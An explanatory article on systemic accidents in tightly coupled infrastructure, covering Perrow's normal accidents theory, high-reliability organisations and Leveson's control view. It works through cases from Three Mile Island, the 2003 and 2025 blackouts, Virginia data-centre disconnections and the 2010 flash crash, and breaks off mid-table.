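# Systemic accidents in tightly coupled software-controlled infrastructure

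## What makes an accident systemic

A systemic accident is an unintended failure that spreads beyond the part where it began and disables a service that many others depend on. Power grids, stock exchanges, air traffic control and cloud computing (renting computers and storage over the internet) are vulnerable because the automated systems that run them act on one another faster than people can follow. The initial fault is often small, such as a mistyped setting or a line of code that had never run before, and the hard part is explaining how it grows. Most of the terms used to explain this come from older research on nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and spacecraft.

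Intent separates an accident from misuse. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives the usual engineering definition of an accident as an unplanned and unacceptable loss. Misuse is harm that someone causes on purpose through a system, including by cyberattack. The same mechanism can be involved in both. An unusual input that stops a pumping station is an accident if it arrives by chance, but misuse if an intruder sends it to stop the station. A company that loses a plant after ignoring warnings may be to blame, but the loss is still an accident if nobody intended it.

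### Three Mile Island

Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partially melted down on 28 March 1979. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ranks it as the most serious accident in US commercial nuclear power history, although the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports that the small radioactive releases had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

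The plant had two water circuits. High-pressure water in the primary circuit carried heat from the reactor core to the secondary circuit, where water turned to steam and drove the turbine. Ohio University's course notes on *Normal Accidents* trace the trouble to perhaps a cup of water that leaked from seals in the secondary circuit's purification equipment and probably caused a false control signal. Two pumps stopped, the turbine shut down, and the core lost its normal cooling.

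Emergency pumps started as designed, but valves that workers had closed during maintenance two days earlier blocked the flow. A repair tag hid one of the two indicator lights that might have revealed this. As temperature and pressure rose, the reactor shut down automatically and a relief valve opened. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open. The operators believed it had shut because of a control panel light that registered only that the closing signal had been sent. All four failures fell within the first thirteen seconds, by the reviewer's count. The relief valve stayed open for 140 minutes and let out 32,000 gallons of water, a third of the coolant.

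The operators then made things worse, though their reasons were sound given what they knew. No instrument measured the water level in the core, as the NRC notes, so they judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a surge tank that controls pressure and absorbs shocks in the pipes. That level was high, so they assumed the core was covered. Their procedures also warned them not to let the tank fill completely, because it could then no longer absorb shocks. They therefore cut back the emergency flow of water, even though the reactor was losing water.

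### Interaction and coupling

Charles Perrow, a Yale sociologist who had until then written mostly about power in organisations, was asked that year to write a position paper on the accident. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he recalls quickly deciding that something other than power was at work. The accident resulted from the way unremarkable failures combined, even though each had a backup. He developed the idea in *Normal Accidents* (1984, reissued in 1999), which sorts systems along two dimensions.

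One dimension is how the parts of a system affect one another. Linear interactions follow an expected sequence, or are easy to see when they don't. A crane operator whose load is about to fall on a boiler can see what is going wrong. Complex interactions follow sequences that nobody planned, or that were planned and then forgotten, and the people in charge cannot see or understand them in time. A system whose parts can interact this way has interactive complexity. Perrow's example is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which scraped a submerged wreck on the Mississippi. Oil leaked from the gash into the pump room and then along a shaft into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The cargo tank and the engine were close together but had no functional connection.

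Perrow's use of "complex" differs from the everyday sense. He counts the manufacture of drugs and fighter aircraft as linear, though it is complicated, and universities as complex, though they need little advanced technology. He also insists that the difference is one of degree, since linear interactions predominate in every system and even the most complex systems have only a few complex interactions.

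The other dimension is coupling. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly affects the next, leaving little time to intervene. The process cannot be delayed, its steps have a fixed order, and only one method produces the result. Any buffers or substitutes must be in place beforehand because nobody will have time to improvise them. Loosely coupled systems allow delays, reordered steps and improvised repairs.

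Each combination has a familiar instance:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Loose coupling** | Assembling a bookcase from a kit. The steps are known, a missing screw is obvious, and the job can wait until the shop opens. | Running a university. One department's new timetable upsets another's examinations in ways nobody expected, but there are weeks to sort it out. |
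| **Tight coupling** | Baking bread. The steps are known, but a loaf in the oven cannot wait while the baker looks for the salt. | Getting to an appointment on a bad morning, when every fallback fails together. |

Perrow illustrates a systemic accident with a bad morning. Someone delayed over coffee rushes out and leaves the keys inside. The spare key is on loan to a friend, the neighbour's car has a broken generator, and the buses are not running. On any other day these facts would have been unrelated. Perrow's two dimensions, complexity and tight coupling, do not always occur together, even within one industry. In its summary of his book, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) judges that many health care organisations are complex in Perrow's sense, but that only hospitals are also tightly coupled, because a process there must finish within a certain time once it has started.

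### What Perrow claimed

A normal accident, or system accident, is Perrow's term for an accident caused by the unforeseen interaction of several failures in a complex, tightly coupled system. Complexity keeps operators from understanding what is happening, and tight coupling leaves them too little time to find out. Perrow argues that such accidents are inevitable in these systems, but he does not claim that they are common. He uses "normal" to express "an integral characteristic of the system, not a statement of frequency", and compares it with death, which is normal even though each person dies only once.

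Good management may not prevent systemic accidents, partly because tight coupling and complexity create conflicting demands over who should have authority. A tightly coupled system needs central control because an action in one place has immediate effects elsewhere, but if the system is also complex, people on the spot need discretion because only those nearest the trouble can work out what it is. Perrow thought that an organisation could not fully satisfy both demands.

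Redundancy means having backups that take over when the main part fails, but backups are also parts, with interactions of their own. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) cites the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

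The popular use of "normal accident" is broader than Perrow's. In his later wording, it is an accident in which everybody tries very hard to be safe but failures combine anyway. He therefore excluded Chernobyl and Fukushima. Fukushima's operating company eventually admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, and Perrow attributed the disaster to management, with complexity and coupling as contributors. For systems that can be changed, he recommended modularity, which means dividing them into units so that a failure in one does not spread to the rest. Where that is impossible and the potential for catastrophe is great, as he believed of existing nuclear plants, he recommended abandoning the technology.

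### Organisations that rarely fail

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and their colleagues studied how some organisations run hazardous technology for long periods with very few accidents. They looked at aircraft carriers, air traffic control, nuclear plants and the operation of power grids. Roberts proposed that an organisation counts as what the group called a high-reliability organisation if it could have failed with catastrophic results tens of thousands of times and did not.

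*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018), a short note that applies the findings to AI, summarises the habits the group identified. Such organisations are preoccupied with failure. They study near misses and treat a quiet period as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. They resist simple explanations and bring in people with different training to argue over what an anomaly means. A small group keeps the whole operation in view at all times. Teams rehearse surprises to become good at improvising, and anyone may raise an alarm and stop the work.

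High-reliability theorists answer the conflict over authority that Perrow described by arguing that authority can stay at the top in routine operation and move to the person who knows most when something goes wrong. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. These theorists also regard redundancy as an asset, particularly redundancy among people. On carriers, at least three people share control over the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft.

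The records of these organisations are real, but they are weaker evidence against Perrow than they seem. Leveson and colleagues point out that picking organisations for their good records cannot show that the habits observed there produced those records. The cases also weren't clearly complex and tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits handovers between them and keeps aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert planes. The original researchers described people who knew almost everything technical about their work, which is very different from the situation Perrow described.

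A sailor's power to stop a landing on an aircraft carrier works as a safeguard because an aborted landing over open sea is nearly always safe. At busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway, and local judgement could not have supplied the information they lacked. High-reliability practices seem best supported where the design already provides slack and a safe state to return to.

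### Safety as control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that both camps wrongly assume accidents begin when something breaks. Reliability is the probability that a part does what its specification requires, while safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. Safety is a property of the whole system, so nobody can say whether a valve is safe without knowing what it connects to.

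The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, is her clearest case. The landing legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during descent, which engineers knew was normal. The software was written to treat such signals as evidence of touchdown, so it shut down the descent engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs, engines and software all performed as specified, but the designers had not considered how the legs and software would interact. A second set of legs or a second copy of the software would not have helped.

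Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Every system has constraints that it must not violate, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Controllers, human or automatic, enforce those constraints by issuing commands and receiving feedback. To do that, each controller needs a model of the process it controls, and many accidents happen because the model no longer matches the process. At Three Mile Island, for example, the operators believed that the core was covered, and the plant had no instrument that could show them otherwise. The same analysis applies to managers and regulators, who also impose constraints and depend on reports from below. Over time, budgets and deadlines can weaken these controls until a small deviation is enough to cause a loss.

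On this view, Perrow identified the right dangers but drew too pessimistic a conclusion. Dulac and colleagues argue that he considered redundancy as the only engineering remedy, when engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design, loosen the coupling or fit interlocks that block dangerous combinations. Engineers don't need to foresee every sequence of events, just as a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without listing every way a ship might sink. These remedies can reduce efficiency, which is often the reason for tight and complex designs, and engineering alone cannot determine how much efficiency to give up. A weakness of Leveson's account is that an investigator can find a constraint that nobody enforced after almost any accident. This makes the approach more convincing as a method of design than as a prediction of where accidents will occur.

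### Can anyone test the theory?

Perrow's theory is open to a similar criticism. In *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, Silvast and Kelman (2013) give two reasons for thinking that no evidence could refute it. The first is that a long record without a normal accident does not rule out a future one. The second is that whether a normal accident has occurred depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system.

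Whether an accident counts as systemic can depend on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. Lake Peigneur drained in seven hours after an accident involving a Texaco drilling rig and a Diamond Crystal mine. Encyclopedia.com's entry *Normal Accidents* attributes the loss to complex interaction and tight coupling among lake, rig and mine, whose operators understood none of the connections. Each company blamed the other. The loss is a system accident only if the analyst treats all three as one system, because in a study of the mine alone it appears as a single external shock.

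Perrow also admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred how complex and tightly coupled an industry was from a rough idea of how often it had system accidents, in which case the theory would partly confirm itself. Raw accident records don't support the theory either. Leveson and colleagues observe that commercial aviation, which he placed among the complex and tightly coupled systems, has a remarkably low accident rate, while mining, which he ranked fairly low, has always been dangerous. This comparison is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because most deaths in mines need not be system accidents and Perrow made no promise about frequency. But for the same reason, a major accident doesn't necessarily confirm the theory. He had expected a major nuclear disaster within a decade of 1984, and Chernobyl followed in 1986, but by his own later definition it was not a normal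 accident.

Silvast and Kelman argue that Perrow's normal accidents perspective deserves a place in design and operation even if it is a truism, because society does not act as though it accepts the idea. Leveson and colleagues more usefully propose measuring the type and degree of coupling in particular designs instead of classifying whole industries, since two power plants, or two versions of one computer network, may differ greatly. Used this way, Perrow's dimensions describe where a fault can spread and how long anyone has to stop it. An investigator can check both without deciding whether the accident was inevitable.

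### Why software is different

Physical parts wear out, and two pumps of the same make usually fail at different times. Replacing a failed pump restores the plant to its earlier condition. Software does not wear out, but it can contain deterministic errors, which are faults in fixed code that produce the same wrong result whenever the same input and state recur. Until that input and state first occur, the error is a latent defect, meaning a fault that is present in a running system but has no effect yet. Years of trouble-free service show only that the triggering conditions have not occurred.

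A missile defence failure in the 1991 Gulf War shows that accidents can arise under ordinary conditions. A Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, describes a timing error that made the Patriot system track missiles less precisely the longer its computer ran. The code stayed the same while the state it worked on changed, so the decline only resembled wear. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but it received no priority because they doubted that anyone would run the computer for so long without restarting it. Ding argues that, because the cause was understood and a remedy existed, this was not a normal accident.

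The difference matters most for redundancy. If two units each fail once in 1,000 demands, the chance that both fail on the same demand is 1 in 1,000 multiplied by the chance that the second fails *given that the first has failed*.

- If the units are independent, the failure of one has no bearing on the other, and the result is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one double failure in a million demands.
- If the units are two copies of the same program, receiving the same input in the same state, the second is certain to fail whenever the first does. The result is 1/1,000 × 1, or one double failure in 1,000 demands.

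The backup program does not make failure less likely, and neither would a third copy. The chance of failure in this example depends on how often the fatal input occurs, and every copy receives that input at the same time. Engineers call the failure of several supposedly separate units from one shared cause a common-mode failure. It happens in hardware too. On the space shuttle Challenger, the failure of the primary O-ring, a rubber seal, led to the failure of the backup, and Leveson and colleagues add that confidence in the backup had helped to persuade managers to launch. Even if only one failure in ten has a cause common to both units, they fail together about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

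Separately written programs can do better than copies of one program if their errors occur on different inputs. But they don't protect against a mistake in the requirements given to all the programmers. Two teams working from the Mars Polar Lander's specification could have written different code that still shut the engines down at the same height. Catching that error would have required a check outside the duplicated software, such as comparing the landing signal with a separate measurement of altitude.

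## Power grids: the blackouts of 2003 and 2025

A power grid connects generators to customers through a network of high-voltage lines. It stores very little energy, so at every moment generators must produce almost exactly what customers consume. Operators closely watch the grid's frequency and voltage. Frequency, the rate at which the current alternates, falls when customers draw more than generators supply and rises when they draw less. In North America it should stay at 60 hertz (cycles per second). Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives the current, differs from place to place and must stay within limits everywhere.

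Excessive current can melt a line, and the wrong frequency can break a turbine's blades. Owners therefore install relays, which measure conditions at one point and open a switch when those conditions pass a limit. This action, called a trip, protects the equipment, but a tripped line's power moves immediately to the lines still in service. If that overloads them, they trip too. The result is a cascading failure, in which each failed part adds load or disturbance to those still working.

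### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The largest blackout in North American history began in northern Ohio on August 14, 2003. It affected an estimated 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand in eight US states and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Parts of the United States had no power for four days.

Operators at FirstEnergy, the local utility, relied on an energy management system, software that collects measurements from the grid and raises an alarm when something important changes. The alarms stopped working shortly after 14:14. The rest of the system continued to collect accurate data, but operators would have had to search for trouble screen by screen. They did not know they needed to, because FirstEnergy had no mechanism to warn them that the alarms had failed.

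The computer trouble and the electrical trouble then developed side by side:

| Time | Control room | High-voltage lines |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Alarm software stops | |
| 14:27 | | Star–South Canton line touches a tree, trips and reconnects |
| 14:41 | Main server fails and a backup takes over | |
| 14:54 | Backup server fails | |
| 15:05 | | Harding–Chamberlin line trips |
| 15:08 | Technicians restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen | |
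| 15:32 | | Hanna–Juniper line trips |
| 15:41 | | Star–South Canton line trips for good |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the technicians that the system is not updating | |
| 16:05:57 | | Sammis–Star line trips and the wider cascade begins |

### The race condition

The alarm software contained a race condition, an error in which the result depends on the timing of two overlapping operations. Suppose a program keeps a count of unread alarms, which stands at 10, and two processes each need to add one. The first process reads 10, but before it writes its answer, the second also reads 10. Each adds one and writes 11, although the correct count is 12. If either process had finished before the other began, the count would have been right.

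In FirstEnergy's system, the XA/21 made by GE Energy, a coding error allowed two processes to write to the same data at once. Programmers usually prevent this with a lock, which makes one process wait until the other has finished. Mike Unum, a manager at GE Energy, explained in The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) that the simultaneous writes corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. An error of the same kind contributed to an outage at Amazon Web Services in 2025.

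The two processes could collide only within a window of milliseconds. GE's engineers took about eight weeks to identify the error and reproduced it only by inserting delays into the code. Unum said that the system had run for more than three million hours, or about 340 years, without triggering the defect. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find such a defect because the same alarms in the same order nearly always produce the right result.

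Unum doubted that more testing would have helped. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI International replied that makers of critical systems were ignoring a large body of research on how to design robust software. Neumann's point is persuasive for race conditions, since a missing lock is a design mistake that a careful reviewer can look for. But the alarm routine had about a million lines of code, and no review of that much code could be guaranteed to find every mistake. A separate program that checked whether alarms were still arriving would have been simpler, and it would have detected the failure whatever the cause.

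FirstEnergy's backup server failed 13 minutes after taking over because the system had transferred the alarm program to it intact, still stalled. A backup should otherwise have been more useful against this error, a race condition, than against most software errors, because a second computer would rarely reproduce a collision that depends on millisecond timing. While both servers were down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took as long as 59 seconds, and the pens on some paper charts drew flat lines at the last valid reading.

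Automatic pages alerted FirstEnergy's technicians to the server failures. They restarted the main server and saw that all its programs were running, but they did not ask the control room whether the alarms worked. When they learned at 15:42 that something was still wrong, they discussed a full restart with the operators. The restart would have shut down every computer in the system, and the operators thought the grid was too precarious to run without them. A full restart early the next morning cleared the fault.

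### Trees and telephone calls

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that the first three large lines to trip in the 2003 blackout touched trees that had grown into space FirstEnergy was supposed to keep clear. Lines sag as they heat up, and accounts of the blackout often describe overloaded lines sagging into trees, but these three were carrying 44, 88 and 93 per cent of their emergency ratings. FirstEnergy cleared vegetation on a five-year cycle, which was normal in the industry.

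Overload mattered more in the next stage. Without the three 345-kilovolt (kV) lines, power moved onto a network of smaller 138-kV lines. Sixteen of these failed, starting at 15:39. One carried at least 160 per cent of its normal rating for about 20 minutes before it sagged into a tree.

People outside the control room noticed the trouble first. American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility, called at 14:32 about the first trip of the Star–South Canton line and called again at 15:19. FirstEnergy's operators had received no alarm, so they saw no problem. The Perry nuclear plant reported voltage spikes and later warned that it might soon have to disconnect. FirstEnergy's operators suspected that the fault was on another company's network. The absence of alarms had much the same effect on them as the misleading indicator light at Three Mile Island, which had persuaded operators there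 that a valve was shut.

An outside organisation, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), also monitored reliability across FirstEnergy and other utilities. It used a state estimator, a program that combines thousands of measurements into one consistent picture of the grid. The program could not produce a reliable result for much of the afternoon because its data did not include the loss of another utility's line. MISO's monitoring and FirstEnergy's alarms failed on the same afternoon for unrelated reasons, the kind of coincidence that Perrow thought complex systems would eventually produce.

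GE (2004) objected to press accounts that blamed its software for the blackout, arguing that operators at monitoring points still had access to accurate information. The Task Force confirmed that correct data continued to reach MISO and AEP. It concluded that the blackout started because FirstEnergy did not understand the weaknesses of its own system, did not know what was happening on it and had not trimmed its trees, and because MISO gave FirstEnergy too little support. The race condition deprived FirstEnergy's operators of warnings during the hour between the first large line trip and the start of the cascade, but it did not bring down any lines.

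They could have used that hour to disconnect some customers deliberately, which engineers call load shedding. The investigators calculated that shedding 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron, about a fortieth of the demand eventually lost, could have prevented the blackout if done before 16:05:57. FirstEnergy had no automatic system to shed load when voltage fell, and its operators did not try to do it manually.

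### How relays spread the collapse

The Sammis–Star line tripped without touching anything. Its relay, like most of those on large transmission lines, worked by dividing voltage by current to obtain a quantity called apparent impedance:

Z = V / I

In a short circuit, current surges and voltage collapses, so apparent impedance (voltage divided by current) drops sharply and the relay disconnects the line. A severe overload can also lower apparent impedance, but by less. At the Star end of the line, voltage had fallen to 90.8 per cent of normal while current had risen to 120 per cent of the line's rating. Apparent impedance was therefore 0.908 / 1.20, or about 76 per cent of its value at normal voltage and full rated load.

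Whether a drop in apparent impedance trips the relay depends on how far away the relay is set to detect faults. Zone 1 covers most of the relay's own line and trips immediately. Zone 2 extends slightly past the far end and trips after a short delay. Zone 3 reaches much further and waits a second or two, so that it trips only if equipment nearer the fault has not cleared it. A distant fault lowers the apparent impedance less than a near one, so zone 3 has to react to smaller drops, which also makes it more likely to trip under heavy load. The Sammis–Star relay tripped on zone 3 as its settings required, although there was no fault.

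Over the next five minutes, another thirteen important lines tripped on zone 3 settings or on zone 2 settings that worked the same way. The relays were on separate lines but shared a response to overload, and the Task Force called them the common mode of failure that accelerated the blackout's spread. Without those trips, the investigators thought, lines might have stayed in service for as long as 20 to 30 minutes before sagging into something. That might have given operators or automatic load shedding time to relieve them.

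Each line that tripped left fewer routes for power into Cleveland and Detroit. At 16:10:38 the last large line into northern Ohio from the east disconnected, and power flowed along the only major path left, around Lake Erie through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario into Michigan. The flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped from about 300 MW to 3,700 MW within a second. Relays along the route responded to the surge as they would to a short circuit, and by 16:10:45 the north-east had separated from the rest of the eastern grid. It then broke into smaller islands, many of which had too little generation to meet demand.

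More than 508 generating units shut down, most of them after the islands had formed, when their output was most needed. Automatic equipment was disconnecting customers at the same time to restore the balance between supply and demand, but the generators' protection had been set without allowing for this. Some generators tripped when voltage fell to 90 per cent of normal, although the Task Force saw no reason for a threshold above 80. Around Cleveland, automatic load shedding removed about 1,750 MW within eleven seconds. Shedding less than that five minutes earlier could have prevented the cascade, but by this point 1,750 MW was not enough.

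Relays also limited the damage. Long lines between Pennsylvania and New York tripped early and helped shield the areas to the south and west, which mostly kept their power. Generators that disconnected were in better condition to help restore supply afterwards. The Task Force therefore wanted to coordinate relay settings rather than abandon relays, so that the protection of individual equipment was balanced against the survival of the grid.

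It also concluded that the blackout was preventable and recommended making compliance with reliability rules mandatory. The blackout was probably not a normal accident by Perrow's later definition, which requires that everyone has tried very hard to be safe. FirstEnergy had let trees grow under its lines and had given its operators no simulator training for emergencies. The rapid spread after 16:05 is closer to what Perrow described, since the relays worked as designed and nobody had time to intervene.

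### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

In the Iberian blackout, voltage in Spain rose too high, whereas in northern Ohio it had been too low. Just after 12:30 on 28 April 2025, generators in Spain began to disconnect, and mainland Spain and Portugal soon lost power. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that the cascade lasted about 90 seconds and cut off all demand in both countries, 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. Full restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

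Losing generators can raise voltage because of reactive power, which moves back and forth between lines and equipment in every cycle of an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A heavily loaded transmission line tends to absorb reactive power, while a lightly loaded one supplies it. Many generators can supply or absorb it, so operators use them to control voltage.

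A generator that absorbs reactive power helps to hold voltage down. If the voltage still exceeds the limit set to protect the generator's equipment, the generator disconnects, and the grid loses both that absorption and the generator's output. The lost output leaves some lines more lightly loaded, so they supply more reactive power. Voltage rises again and may push another generator past its limit.

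Whether the process stops depends on how much further loss each disconnection causes. Suppose every 100 MW that disconnects causes another *r* × 100 MW to disconnect. If *r* is less than 1, an initial loss of 100 MW grows to a total of 100 / (1 − *r*) MW, which is 200 MW when *r* is 0.5. If *r* is 1 or more, the losses continue until nothing is left to disconnect. In a real grid, *r* changes from moment to moment and rises as voltage approaches the limits of more generators.

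Load shedding, or disconnecting customers, helps to restore frequency after generators are lost, but it also reduces the flow on the lines and can raise voltage further. It could therefore have worsened the voltage problem in Spain, although it might have prevented the blackout in Ohio.

ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published the final report of a 49-member expert panel on the 2025 blackout. The panel found that many factors interacted. Power and voltage swung back and forth across the grid (oscillations), and the control of voltage and reactive power had gaps. Practices for regulating voltage differed, some generators reduced output rapidly or disconnected, and the ability to stabilise the grid was uneven.

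Small solar installations may have made the problem harder to see. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* cites manufacturers' data showing that many inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, tripped on high voltage on the day of the blackout. The ENTSO-E panel warned that inverters can trip this way even while voltage on the main transmission network is within acceptable limits. An operator watching only the transmission network could therefore lose generation without seeing a voltage that explained it.

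### The dispute over responsibility

The panel blamed no single party. Maturana and Blackburn (2026), writing for Euronews, report that the panel described a "perfect storm of multiple factors" and cited the Iberian system's inability to control high voltage. That points towards the people and rules responsible for voltage control. But the panel also listed generator disconnections among the causes, which raises the question of whether some plants disconnected too readily.

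Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's transmission grid and had a member on the panel, denied wrongdoing (PV Tech, *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*). Solar and renewable energy associations said in a joint statement that solar power and batteries could make the grid more stable under the right rules. They also called for grid operators and generators to share information more transparently. The Spanish government rejected claims that reliance on renewable energy had left the grid vulnerable.

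Much of the disagreement is about the voltage at the moment each generator disconnected. A plant failed to meet its obligation if it disconnected while voltage was still in the range it was required to tolerate, but if voltage had already gone beyond that range, the plant was responding to someone else's failure to control it. Responsibility for the high voltage is also hard to assign because operators depend on generators to absorb reactive power. The operator could have arranged too little absorption, or plants could have delivered less than they should have. Blame therefore has to be assigned plant by plant, and the panel's account of interacting causes does not require either side to have been solely at fault.

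### Data centres in Virginia

On 10 July 2024, data centres in Virginia drawing about 1,500 MW dropped off the grid almost simultaneously. No blackout followed. Grid planners had prepared for sudden losses of generation but not for losses of demand on this scale. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the continent's main power networks, investigated.

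NERC's *Incident Review* traces the event to a failed lightning arrester on a 230-kV line. Most faults on power lines are temporary, so automatic equipment commonly reconnects a tripped line in case the fault has cleared. On this line, the equipment was set to make three attempts from each end. Because the fault was permanent, six short circuits occurred in 82 seconds. Relays cleared each one correctly in less than a tenth of a second, but each short circuit briefly cut the local voltage to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

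Data centres have batteries or flywheels to keep their computers running through such dips. Battery systems generally return to grid power once the voltage recovers, but many sites also counted the dips. A typical setting moved the whole site to backup power after three dips within a minute and kept it there until somebody reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid together and did not return for hours.

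Each part of this sequence had a sensible purpose. Reconnecting a line quickly restores service after a temporary fault, and a data centre has good reason to expect worse after repeated dips. But the routine for restoring the line produced the repeated dips that triggered the data centres' disconnection from the grid, which makes this a complex interaction in Perrow's sense. It was also a common-mode event, because sites with separate equipment had similar settings and so responded to the same signal at the same instant.

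Frequency rose only to 60.047 hertz and returned to normal in about four minutes. Voltage reached 7 per cent above its nominal level, and operators brought it down by switching off capacitors, which supply reactive power. NERC judged that the incident had not put the grid in serious danger, but it was concerned that the number of data centres was growing quickly and that a larger loss could be harder to control.

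PJM, which operates the grid across much of the eastern United States, recorded another loss of about 1,500 MW in the same utility's area in February 2025. On 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure disconnected a 230-kV line in Northern Virginia, and 2,970 MW of data-centre demand moved to backup power. The resulting rise in voltage caused a second group of data centres, drawing 1,099 MW, to disconnect as well. PJM puts the total loss at about 3,800 MW, its largest of this kind.

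The second wave resembled the Iberian mechanism, except that customers were disconnecting. It was about 37% of the size of the first, and no third wave followed. PJM's operators restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes. The grid had enough margin that day, but the event shows that disconnections by data centres can set off further disconnections.

### Rules for staying connected

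Ride-through is the ability to stay connected to the grid through a brief disturbance. A data centre that disconnects early protects its own computers, but the resulting swing in voltage or frequency affects everyone else on the grid. Power Magazine notes that these effects do not appear as a problem in a data centre's own records, and suggests that this is why the industry was slow to act. Generator owners face a similar choice when they set their protective relays. In each case, equipment can work as its owner intended while the grid loses a line, a generator or a large block of demand it needs to stay stable.

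Requiring all equipment to stay connected for longer would not be enough, because some disturbances can damage it. Any requirement should also specify how severe a disturbance each type of equipment must tolerate. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, thinks data centres are currently far too sensitive and should not have disconnected in July 2026, when the relays had cleared the fault normally. PJM had encountered the same problem with wind and solar inverters that disconnected during minor disturbances, and approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for them in 2019.

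NERC has so far responded to data centres mostly with warnings and preparation. It created a task force on large loads in August 2024, and its incident review advised grid operators to study how much demand a single fault might remove and to allow for this when setting lines to reconnect. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, presented the data centres' counting rule to the industry as "3 strikes you're out". NERC's *Incident Review* (2026) describes similar behaviour at cryptocurrency mines, and its *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) concludes that NERC must act now on the risks from large computing loads.

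NERC's mandatory standards did not yet cover those loads when the July 2026 disturbance occurred. Six days earlier, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the US regulator that oversees the standards, had ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable rules for those loads by 31 December 2026. According to PJM, that first set will not specify how large a voltage or frequency swing a data centre must ride through. PJM expects those requirements in 2027.

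## Automated trading: the flash crash of 2010 and Knight Capital in 2012

Prices balance supply and demand in a financial market, whereas a power grid relies on an operator to do so. When more people want to sell than to buy, the price falls until enough buyers come forward. This works smoothly only while the market has liquidity, meaning that someone can trade a large amount quickly without moving the price much. Liquidity depends on intermediaries, who buy from one investor and hope to sell to another soon afterwards. By 2010 many of them were high-frequency traders, whose computers trade thousands of times a day and rarely hold much for long.

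In the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4 per cent fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, investigated the crash together. Their staff published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, in September 2010.

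### A selling rule that ignored price

The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. At 14:32 New York time, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. The official account did not name the seller, but officials identified it as Waddell & Reed of Kansas, according to a New York Times article quoted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that also reprints the account's executive summary.

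The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The rule was meant to limit disruption, since a large order should disturb a busy market less than a quiet one, but it treated volume as a measure of how much buyers would take. The program did not learn from the effects of its own sales, and it had no instruction to slow down when prices fell.

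The same fund group had made a sale of at least this size within the previous year. That time it combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time as well as volume, and it needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May. The market on 6 May was also unusually thin, after a day of bad news about Greek debt. Standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion, less than the value of the fund's order.

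### How resale sped up the selling

High-frequency traders were probably among the first buyers. They did not want to keep the contracts, so they resold them, often to one another, and each resale added to the trading volume that determined how fast the program sold.

As a simplified example, suppose other investors trade 9,100 contracts a minute and the program sells 900, or 9 per cent of the 10,000 total. Suppose also that, from minute 1, fast traders resell each contract they buy from the program five times before it reaches a buyer who keeps it.

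| Minute | Program sells | Resales | Other trading | Total volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 0 | 9,100 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 900 | 4,500 | 9,100 | 14,500 |
| 2 | 1,305 | 6,525 | 9,100 | 16,930 |
| 3 | 1,524 | 7,618 | 9,100 | 18,242 |
| 4 | 1,642 | 8,209 | 9,100 | 18,951 |

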